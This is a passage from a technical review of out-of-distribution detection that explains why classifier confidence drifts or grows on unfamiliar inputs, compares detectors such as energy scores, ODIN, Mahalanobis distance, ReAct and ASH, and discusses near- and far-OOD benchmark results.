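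They tested this on eight datasets, with shifts such as noisy versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet classes, skin images from other countries and Amazon reviews by other users. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple model to distinguish the shifted inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. The predictions moved closer to the constant as the score rose. This held for three loss functions, convolutional networks and a text transformer.

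The review data are weaker evidence than the rest. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified, and misclassified inputs tend to get lower confidence anyway. Their study also covers covariate shift but not new classes. The drift towards the constant solution is often far from complete, so a network can remain badly overconfident. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network still averaged 77% confidence on Gaussian noise, where the constant solution would give 10%.

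Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what happens to the features:

1. Training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to a few directions in the space of activations, namely the ones that familiar inputs produce.
2. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that line up less well with those directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result.
3. The loss repeats from layer to layer, and little of the input's signal reaches the output.
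4. What remains comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. These happen to produce roughly the optimal constant solution.

They checked these steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank, and less of it lay along the directions the weights respond to. When they replaced the signal in a late layer with zeros, the output closely matched the constant. Networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation showed similar trends, as did a larger ImageNet network.

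Kang and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified kind of deep ReLU network. Training pushes each layer towards responding to a single direction, so if the activations at any one layer lack a component in that direction, they have almost no effect on the output. They hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs produce such activations, and their measurements support this, but the proof doesn't show it.

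*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for networks trained well past the point where they fit the training data. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the average features of an OOD class shrink to zero and the output becomes maximally uncertain. But the paper defines OOD inputs as ones whose features are orthogonal to those of the training classes. This assumes much of what needs to be shown, because an OOD input may well share many features with a training class, as a fox does with a dog.

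Kang and colleagues report two cases where predictions do not drift towards the constant. In the first, they altered digits slightly to mislead an MNIST classifier, and the altered digits produced larger activations than the originals and predictions further from the constant. In the second, a network estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the effect of an unfamiliar input depends on whether it contains something the network responds to, which is hard to know in advance.

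Where the drift does occur, a designer can choose the network's fallback behavior. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess has an expected reward of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so a network that can't tell which class is right predicts −3.5 for every class and abstains. These networks abstained more often as the shifts grew. A standard classifier on the same task almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data.

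### How both findings can be true

Hein and colleagues make an input larger without changing what it looks like, whereas Kang and colleagues change how inputs look without making them much larger. As a simplification, suppose the logit gap between two classes equals the input's size multiplied by how well it matches the patterns the network has learned. A familiar photograph with a size of 1 and a match of 6 gets 99.8% confidence. A strange photograph of the same size with a match of 1 gets 73%. Multiplying the strange photograph's pixel values by 6 raises its confidence to 99.8% too.

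The assumptions of the two proofs are consistent with this. Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theory caps their length. Photographs have limited pixel values, so the drift towards a constant usually describes them better, though it can fail, as it did with the clipped noise.

Ziomek and colleagues add that when inputs have very many dimensions, most training inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, and the conditions for their proof of unlimited growth rarely hold. Their similarity measure is also roughly constant for inputs that aren't very large, which would produce constant predictions like those Kang and colleagues saw.

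*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also accepts both results, each in its own regime. It considers drifting to a constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than an absurd one. This concern is fair for a network that estimates someone's age. For a classifier, though, the constant is an openly uncertain answer, which is what a user should want when the network can't handle an input.

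### Architectures with guarantees

Two repairs give ReLU classifiers a guarantee for distant inputs. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trace the problem to treating the trained weights as certain. They replace the weights of the last layer with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the trained values, and average the predictions over it. For two classes, the averaged confidence is approximately the sigmoid of the size of

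$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot h}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} \, h^\top \Sigma h}}$$

Here $h$ is the feature vector, $\mu$ holds the trained weights and $\Sigma$ describes how uncertain they are. When the features grow very large, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so $z$ levels off. For example, suppose there is a single feature, and its weight has a trained value of 2 and a variance of 4. As the feature rises from 1 to 10, the ordinary confidence rises from 88% to nearly 100%. The averaged confidence rises from 78% to 83% and stays there as the feature grows further.

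So confidence is guaranteed to stay below a ceiling under 100%, but that ceiling can still be high. A larger variance lowers the ceiling, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore tuned the variance to keep confidence high on ordinary validation images and low on noise. The method works on an already trained network, and with two classes it never changes the predicted class.

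They tested it on uniform noise multiplied by 100 for two-class networks and by 2,000 for ten-class networks. Each table cell shows the mean confidence on the noise, followed by the AUROC for distinguishing the noise from real images.

| Network | Ordinary | Last layer averaged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 98.9%, 11% | 50.6%, 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 98.7%, 11% | 17.4%, 100% |
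| MNIST, ten classes | 100%, 0.1% | 99.9%, 10% |

An AUROC of 11% is far worse than guessing, because the ordinary networks were usually more confident about the noise than about real photographs. The repair worked for CIFAR-10 but failed for ten-class MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that their Bayesian methods all do well on distant inputs, but the MNIST result doesn't fit that conclusion, and their theorem covers only two classes. A more compute-intensive version that treats the weights of every layer as uncertain did work on MNIST, with a confidence of 56% and an AUROC of 97%.

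The repair changed little on realistic unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC from 95.8% to 96.4% against house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% against photographs of scenes. The same three researchers then published *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). Rashid and colleagues say its method was built only for distant inputs and treats nearby ones as an afterthought.

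Their own fix, PreLoad, adds an extra class for "none of these". Its logit is a weighted sum of the *squared* features, with weights constrained to be positive, so it grows faster than the other logits as the features get larger. Suppose the leading class has a logit of $2s$ and the extra class has a logit of $0.1s^2 - 5$, where $s$ is the size of the features. At $s = 10$ the leading class has the higher logit (20 versus 5), but at $s = 30$ the extra class does (85 versus 60).

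Rashid and colleagues proved that with this extra class, confidence in the original classes can't tend to 100%, whatever network produces the features. They also proved that for ReLU networks, under a mild condition like Hein and colleagues', scaling up almost any input eventually makes the extra class the prediction. On noise multiplied by 10,000, ordinary networks had an FPR@95 of 99% to 100% on all five datasets tested, while PreLoad had 0%.

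PreLoad also did well on more realistic images, but the squared features probably contributed little to that. Its FPR@95 for CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, was 6.0%, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary network. An extra class with an ordinary logit reached 5.7%. Both methods trained their extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images as examples of the unknown, while the ordinary network was not trained on them. The squared features mattered on the scaled noise, where the extra class with an ordinary logit failed in some runs.

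If Kang and colleagues are right that realistic unfamiliar inputs have small features, squaring makes those inputs harder to detect. Small features make the squared sum small, so the extra class must rely on its offset and training to get the highest score.

### What changes with transformers

The scaling argument doesn't carry over directly to a language model, because its input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with a fixed vector, and can't be scaled up. But transformers also process numbers, and researchers have tested what happens when those numbers grow.

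In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers to read some points on a polynomial curve and predict the next one. The training polynomials had coefficients between −1 and 1. On straight lines with coefficients in this range, the mean squared error was 0.000009. The error rose to 0.04 when the range was doubled and to 27 when the range was ten times as wide. Ordinary least squares, given the same points, is exact at every range.

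The transformer's predictions stopped following the curve and settled at fixed upper and lower limits. Naim and colleagues proved that normalisation just before the output layer bounds the predictions. Normalisation inside the earlier layers doesn't, because each layer adds its output to a running vector that can carry large values past the normalisation. When they trained a transformer without the final normalisation, the hard limit disappeared, but the error still grew sharply. A classifier with this final normalisation would have bounded logits, so its confidence would stay below 100% but could still be high.

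The growth that Hein and colleagues found at the output can also occur inside a transformer. Its attention layers use a softmax to assign a weight to each token. *SSA* (2025) shows that large inputs widen the gaps between the scores until one token gets nearly all the weight, whether or not it is relevant. With 100 tokens, a lead of 10 over all the other scores gives one token 99.5% of the weight.

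A proof about distant inputs may cover few cases. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for transformers that classify rows of a table. It briefly retrains the model's output stage to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch while still getting a set of known examples right. This is easier when the model is unsure about the batch, which they expect after a harmful shift. They proved that the monitor's average signal differs between familiar and shifted batches if the shift is severe enough. The proof's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it, although the mechanism behind it appeared on nine of them.

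## Which other signals can reveal an unfamiliar input?

A detector can use information that confidence leaves out: the size of the logits, the position of the input's features relative to those of the training data, the disagreement between several networks, or an estimate of the input's probability. Each signal works only if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in the expected way.

### Keeping the level of the logits

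Suppose a three-class network outputs logits of 10, 5 and 5 for one photograph and 5, 0 and 0 for another. The softmax gives both the same confidence, as it did with the fox and the airplane, but two other scores differ between them.

| Logits | Confidence (MSP) | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | 10 | 10.01 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | 5 | 5.01 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.500 | 10 | 10.69 |

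The *maximum logit* is $\max_k z_k$. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with many similar classes. Such a classifier may give high logits to two breeds of dog and split the probability between them, as in the last row. MSP would flag this photograph, even though only the breed is uncertain. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76% to 86%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, it made almost no difference.

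The *energy score* uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as the negative of the log-sum-exp, so familiar inputs should have a low energy and a high score:

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

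Liu and colleagues also argue that the score tracks the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes up the logit of the correct class. This argument seems too strong. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves its training loss unchanged, so the loss does not guarantee that familiar images get larger logits, though they tend to in trained networks.

The energy score can also be misleading when there are many classes, because many weak matches can score higher than one clear match. A thousand logits of 3 give a score of 9.9, while one logit of 9 and 999 zeros give 9.1. Neither score solves the problem of scaled-up inputs in ReLU networks, because both can grow without limit along with the logits.

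### Changing the temperature and the input

Liang and colleagues kept the softmax but changed what goes into it. Their detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, often 1,000, and takes the largest resulting probability:

$$S(x; T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_j (z_{\max} - z_j)}$$

The approximation holds when $T$ is large, and it shows that the score then ranks inputs by the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Ordinary confidence depends mostly on the logits closest to the largest. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat", and 0 for "car" and "truck", while an unfamiliar image gets 5, 1, 1 and 1. Ordinary confidence is lower for the dog (88%) than for the unfamiliar image (95%), because dogs resemble cats. But the dog's average gap is 7.3, compared with 4 for the unfamiliar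 image, so a high temperature reverses the order. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in their networks, where the logits below the largest were more spread out for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) is only partly right to attribute ODIN's success to a return from probabilities to logits. At high temperatures, ODIN's score is almost linear in the logits, but it still depends only on the differences between them, so logits of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) get the same score at every temperature.

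ODIN's other step changes each pixel very slightly, in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\right)$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this raises $\log S$ by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so the scores of familiar images rise more. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

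They chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset they later tested on. They report that the choice of tuning images matters little, but someone deploying a detector may have no unfamiliar images to tune on. The pixel step also requires inputs that can change by tiny amounts. For DNA sequences, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had to perturb the input to the network's last layer instead.

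### Measuring distance between features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features are from the typical features of each class. They compute the mean $\mu_k$ of the training features for each class $k$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around those means. The score is the negative squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the closest mean:

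$$M(x) = -\min_k \, (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, moving two units from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second.

Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that if each class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities take the form of a softmax. But a network can have a softmax output without Gaussian features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class in a trained network and rejected the Gaussian assumption.

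The Mahalanobis distance can also hide a useful signal, because it adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including those in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10. The two sets differed clearly only in the 120 directions with the most variance, and the remaining directions masked the difference. Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. This nearly cancels the contributions of the uninformative directions, and it raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%.

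Another way to avoid the Gaussian assumption is to compare the input with individual training examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues scale every feature vector to length one, $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example:

$$S(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image nearby. They found that plain nearest-neighbour distance worked poorly on an ordinary classifier's features, and that scaling the features to length one was essential. But scaling discards the size of the features, which may be informative. Kang and colleagues, for example, observed weak activations on unfamiliar inputs.

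Both distances depend on what the network learned to represent. If training did not require it to distinguish foxes from dogs, a fox's features may lie among those of dogs, and no distance will reveal it. When Sun, Ming and colleagues trained the network to pull features of the same class together and push those of different classes apart, their method's average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 29% to 11%.

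### Trimming the activations

Some detectors alter the features before computing the logits. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that unfamiliar images often produce very large activations in a few units of the last hidden layer. These spikes can raise the logits as much as a real match would. ReAct caps every feature at a constant $c$,

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c),$$

and then computes the energy score as usual. They set $c$ so that 90% of activations on familiar data fall below it. Kang and colleagues' shrinking features don't contradict this, because a feature vector can be small overall and still have a few large entries.

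ASH, introduced by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, does almost the opposite. It sets the smallest activations, often 90% of the total, to zero and enlarges the rest. In its main version, it multiplies each remaining activation by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the activations before and after the removal. It then also computes the energy score.

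In an invented example of how ReAct and ASH can help, a network has four features, each with a weight of 2.5 for the winning class. ReAct caps each feature's value at 1, and ASH removes the half of the features with the lowest values.

| | Features | Original logit | With ReAct | With ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 | 9.0 | 8.75 | 29.2 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.1, 0.2, 3.4, 0.1 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 25.9 |

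The unfamiliar image starts with the higher logit because of one spike. ReAct removes most of the spike. ASH keeps it, but removing small activations takes away a larger share of the familiar image's total activation, so the familiar image gets a larger multiplier (5.6 against 2.9). Both methods favour activation spread across many units. Without the multiplier, ASH would still leave the unfamiliar image with the higher logit (9.0 against 5.25). On ImageNet, Djurisic and colleagues likewise found that removing small activations helped only a little, lowering the FPR@95 from 58% to 50%, while removing and scaling together lowered it to 23%.

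These methods fail when familiar and unfamiliar activations don't differ in this way, or when the cap lowers too many familiar activations. Lowering ReAct's cap from the 90th to the 65th percentile raised its FPR@95 from 31% to 75%, worse than the 58% without any cap. ASH's performance also depends heavily on the network and the data. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) report an average AUROC of 89% for ASH and 82% for MSP on ImageNet, but 77% for ASH and 90% for MSP on CIFAR-10.

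### Disagreement between networks

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is a signal that no single network's output contains. Suppose two networks both give one photograph 50% "cat" and 50% "dog", but on another photograph, as in the earlier case, one gives 99% "cat" and the other 99% "dog". The averages are the same for both photographs, so the ensemble's confidence doesn't show the disagreement.

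The ambiguous photograph shows *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the label even if the model is right. The disputed one shows *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. Entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, separates them. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with predictions $p_m$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$:

$$H[\bar{p}] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + \text{disagreement}$$

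Both photographs have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the ambiguous one, all of it comes from the individual networks' uncertainty about the label. For the disputed one, that source accounts for only 0.08 bits, and the other 0.92 come from disagreement between the networks.

Disagreement is the more relevant signal for unfamiliar inputs, because the training data determine what the networks should predict on familiar inputs, but their predictions can differ on others. More training data of the right kind would reduce disagreement, but would not make an ambiguous photograph clearer. However, networks with the same design and training data may all learn that pointed ears and fur mean "dog", and then confidently label a fox as a dog. Such shared errors may explain why Ovadia and colleagues' ensemble was so often wrong at high confidence on unfamiliar bacteria.

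### Why not model the inputs directly?

The methods so far start from a classifier, which learns how likely each label is given an input. A *generative model* instead learns how likely the input itself is. One could train such a model on familiar data and flag any input it assigns a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood can fail completely as a signal of unfamiliar input. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. Glow is a *flow*, a model that converts images into simple noise by reversible steps and can therefore compute their likelihood exactly. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value and images of house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits,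 so the model assigned a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the likelihood of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on.

Two other types of generative model gave the same result, as did several other pairs of datasets. Stopping training early didn't prevent it. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than the house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by the averages and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. House numbers have a similar average to CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around it. If each of 3,072 pixel values independently followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely single image would have every value at 0. Yet practically no sample would look like that, because vastly more images lie further out. Images drawn with a standard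 deviation of 0.5 instead would have a log-likelihood about 1,150 higher, on average, than images from the distribution itself. The difference in variance also explains the asymmetry, since CIFAR-10 varies more than the house numbers do.

A related explanation is that simple images are easier to predict. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) notes that the reversal is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

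Ren, Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in DNA. Their model's likelihood depended heavily on what share of a sequence consisted of the bases G and C, and it separated known from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 63%. They suggest that an input has a background part, such as this base composition, and a meaningful part, such as the patterns that characterise a species. The background can dominate the likelihood. To remove it, they train a second model on corrupted copies of the training data, with perhaps 10% to 20% of the positions replaced at random. The corruption destroys most of the patterns but leaves the general statistics. The score is the *likelihood ratio*:

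$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{full}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels in the likelihood ratio, which then measures how much the learned patterns help to explain the input. Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to features. The likelihood ratio improved on the plain likelihood for both images and DNA, but its performance depends on how much the background model's training data is corrupted. With too little corruption, the background model also learns the meaningful patterns, and they cancel too. Ren, Liu and colleagues tuned the amount of corruption on other unfamiliar data, or on simulated examples when they had none.

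A better generative model would not necessarily fix the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true density of the familiar inputs is the same at −2 as at 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Using this density as the score gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model wrongly centred far below zero assigns higher density to lower numbers throughout this range and reaches about 92%. That is the best possible result here, because the model ranks inputs exactly as the ratio of the two true densities would. But computing that ratio requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

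Recent repairs add other information. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a stored bank of familiar examples. The method perturbs less similar inputs more strongly, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs. It works even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored examples.

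*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a probabilistic circuit, a generative model that computes the likelihood of an input through a hierarchy of simpler calculations. The method uses the intermediate results as well as the final likelihood, so it can distinguish two sets of inputs even when their likelihoods are similar. Because it tests whole batches, it can detect that incoming data have changed but can't identify which input is unfamiliar.

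### Curvature as a signal

Park and colleagues use *curvature*, which measures how sharply a quantity bends as its inputs change. They first measured the curvature of the loss with respect to a network's weights. On ImageNet, a standard summary of it, the trace of the Hessian matrix, was about 27,000 for familiar images, 47,000 for near-OOD images and 61,000 for far-OOD images. Computing this for every input is slow, so their detector, FOLD, measures the curvature of the log-sum-exp with respect to the features instead. For a linear output layer with class weights $w_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, the trace works out as

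$$\sum_k p_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

This is the spread of the class weights around their average, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. It is near zero when one class has almost all the probability. It is small when the probability is split between classes with similar weights, such as two breeds of dog, and larger when it is split between a dog and a truck. FOLD therefore reduces the problem with similar classes that motivated the use of the maximum logit.

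Used alone, this curvature can make an unfamiliar input with large features look familiar, just as confidence can. Park and colleagues therefore divide the features by their length raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before computing the score. The best power varies a great deal. Removing the length entirely ($\alpha = 1$) raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 92%, but lowered it from 88% to 62% on a 200-class version of ImageNet, because the length there carried much of the signal.

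To choose $\alpha$ without unfamiliar examples, they take familiar images and delete the logit of the correct class, leaving only the wrong classes. They then pick the $\alpha$ that best separates these altered outputs from the originals. The altered outputs imitate those of unfamiliar inputs imperfectly, because the features still come from familiar images. On the full ImageNet, this procedure gave an AUROC of 84.4%, compared with 85.7% for the fixed $\alpha$ they also tested.

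## Why are near-OOD inputs harder to detect than far-OOD inputs?

Near-OOD inputs have most of the features that a classifier uses to recognise its known classes, so a detector has little to distinguish them by. A fox has the fur, snout and pointed ears of a dog, while an airplane has none of these. On the standard ImageNet benchmark, the best detectors now separate far-OOD images from familiar ones almost perfectly but still make many mistakes on near-OOD images. Part of that difference comes from how the images were sorted into near-OOD and far-OOD groups.

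### What OpenOOD found

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on four benchmarks. Each benchmark has a training set, which defines the known classes, and several test sets of images from other classes. The table lists three of the benchmarks, and the fourth uses 200 of the ImageNet classes.

| Training set | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
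| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of objects. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the 1,000-class ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets contain digits (MNIST and SVHN), close-ups of surfaces (Textures), scenes (Places365), wildlife (iNaturalist) and assorted photographs (OpenImage-O).

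For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues applied the detectors to a ResNet-50. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over the test sets in each group:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
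| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH scores about ten points higher than MSP on far-OOD images, eliminating 71% of MSP's ranking mistakes, but only about two points higher on near-OOD images, eliminating 9%. Nearest-neighbour distance scores five points higher than MSP on far-OOD images and five points lower on near-OOD images, so someone who chose a detector by its far-OOD results could get one that detects near-OOD images less well than MSP, the simplest baseline.

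The ranking also depends on the network. ASH had the best results of any detector on the ResNet-50, but *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that ASH's AUROC on a ViT was 53% for near-OOD inputs and 52% for far-OOD inputs. On a Swin transformer, both were below 50%.

The CIFAR results are less one-sided. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, MSP scored slightly lower on near-OOD than on far-OOD (88.0% against 90.7%). With CIFAR-100, MSP scored higher on near-OOD than on far-OOD (80.3% against 77.8%), as did the energy score (80.9% against 79.8%), while relative Mahalanobis distance scored higher on far-OOD (82.9% against 80.2%).

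The reversal may occur because CIFAR-100 has many similar classes. An unfamiliar animal can resemble several of them, which splits the probability and lowers the confidence. A handwritten digit resembles none of them, and training doesn't determine how confident the network will be about it. As with the speech recognisers, MSP does best on inputs that confuse the classifier.

### How much of the gap is built in?

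Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR test sets by content, putting photographs of other objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. They considered ImageNet's 1,000 classes too diverse for this, so they labeled the test sets on which detectors performed poorly as near-OOD. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly by construction, and the gap of 9 to 19 points in the table is not independent evidence that they are harder.

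Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a different rule in the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD*, where a set counted as far-OOD only if its images also had an obvious covariate shift. Their far-OOD group for ImageNet consisted of Textures, MNIST and SVHN. They listed iNaturalist and OpenImage-O separately, and these joined the far-OOD group only in version 1.5. Far-OOD averages on ImageNet can therefore cover quite different images depending on the version.

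Sorting OOD inputs by how hard they are to detect can create a spurious pattern. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) retracts a correlation of −0.79 from an earlier version of the paper, which seemed to show that ordinary detectors fall further behind a supervised one as OOD inputs get closer to the training data. The earlier version had used a detection score to measure closeness. With a measure that didn't depend on detection, the correlation was −0.035.

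The CIFAR results are better evidence, because nobody used detectors to form those groups. They suggest a real gap whose size and even direction depend on the detector. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) shows the gap more clearly, using the best specialised methods of the time. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, several of these methods reached almost 99% against house numbers, while the best result against CIFAR-10 was about 85%.

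The unequal progress on ImageNet is harder to interpret. Sorting the test sets into near and far groups may have contributed to it, since any set on which the newer detectors did very well would have ended up in the far group. Zhang and colleagues suggest another cause, that researchers mostly designed and evaluated their methods on far-OOD data.

### Shared features

Suppose a classifier's logit for "dog" is the sum of three features, for fur, a snout and pointed ears. A dog activates them at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a fox at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and an airplane at 0.1, 0 and 0.2. The sums are 2.4, 2.6 and 0.3. A minimum threshold on the sum can reject the airplane and accept the dog, but any minimum high enough to reject the fox would also reject the dog.

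Another feature, such as a bushy tail with a white tip, might identify the fox. The network may never have learned this feature, or it may have learned it but the feature has little effect on the detector's score. The first problem requires better training, and the second requires a better score.

Shin and Kim offer this explanation for the gap in real networks. They argue that far-OOD images largely fail to activate the features typical of the class that the network predicts, whereas near-OOD images activate them much as familiar images do. They then built a score, PLUS, to look for small irregularities within those features:

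1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, here of 6,144.
2. For each class, they select the 16 directions that are most active on its training images.
3. For a new image, they measure the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class within those 16 directions, using that class's own covariance.
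4. They put this distance and an existing detector's score on the same scale, and add them with a weight of one half on the distance.

Adding the distance raised the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks. They then tested whether the choice of directions mattered by combining the distance with a recent version of the Mahalanobis detector. On a ResNet-50, that detector alone had a near-OOD AUROC of 74.7%. Adding the distance along 16 random directions lowered the AUROC to 74.5%, while adding the distance along the class's own directions raised it to 78.2%. The class's own directions gave smaller gains on the two transformers in this test, 1.4 and 2.0 points.

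So near-OOD images activate the features of the predicted class, but in slightly unusual proportions, and a detector can use some of that difference. The Textures images fit less well with the explanation that far-OOD images generally fail to activate those features. On the transformers, the new distance alone separated iNaturalist from ImageNet with an AUROC of about 89%, but Textures with only 74% to 78%. Shin and Kim attribute the lower score to textures deviating little within the predicted class's directions, whereas the explanation implies that they should deviate a lot.

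In one of Balachandran's experiments, a network's responses contained information that the detectors missed. The network was trained to classify newsgroup posts, without any from the group about Mac hardware. Three detectors fitted only on familiar posts separated the Mac posts from them with AUROCs of 51% to 60%, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both reached 88%. The detectors could measure how far a post was from the familiar ones, but they had no Mac examples from which to learn the direction that distinguished the Mac posts.

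### Does better training help?

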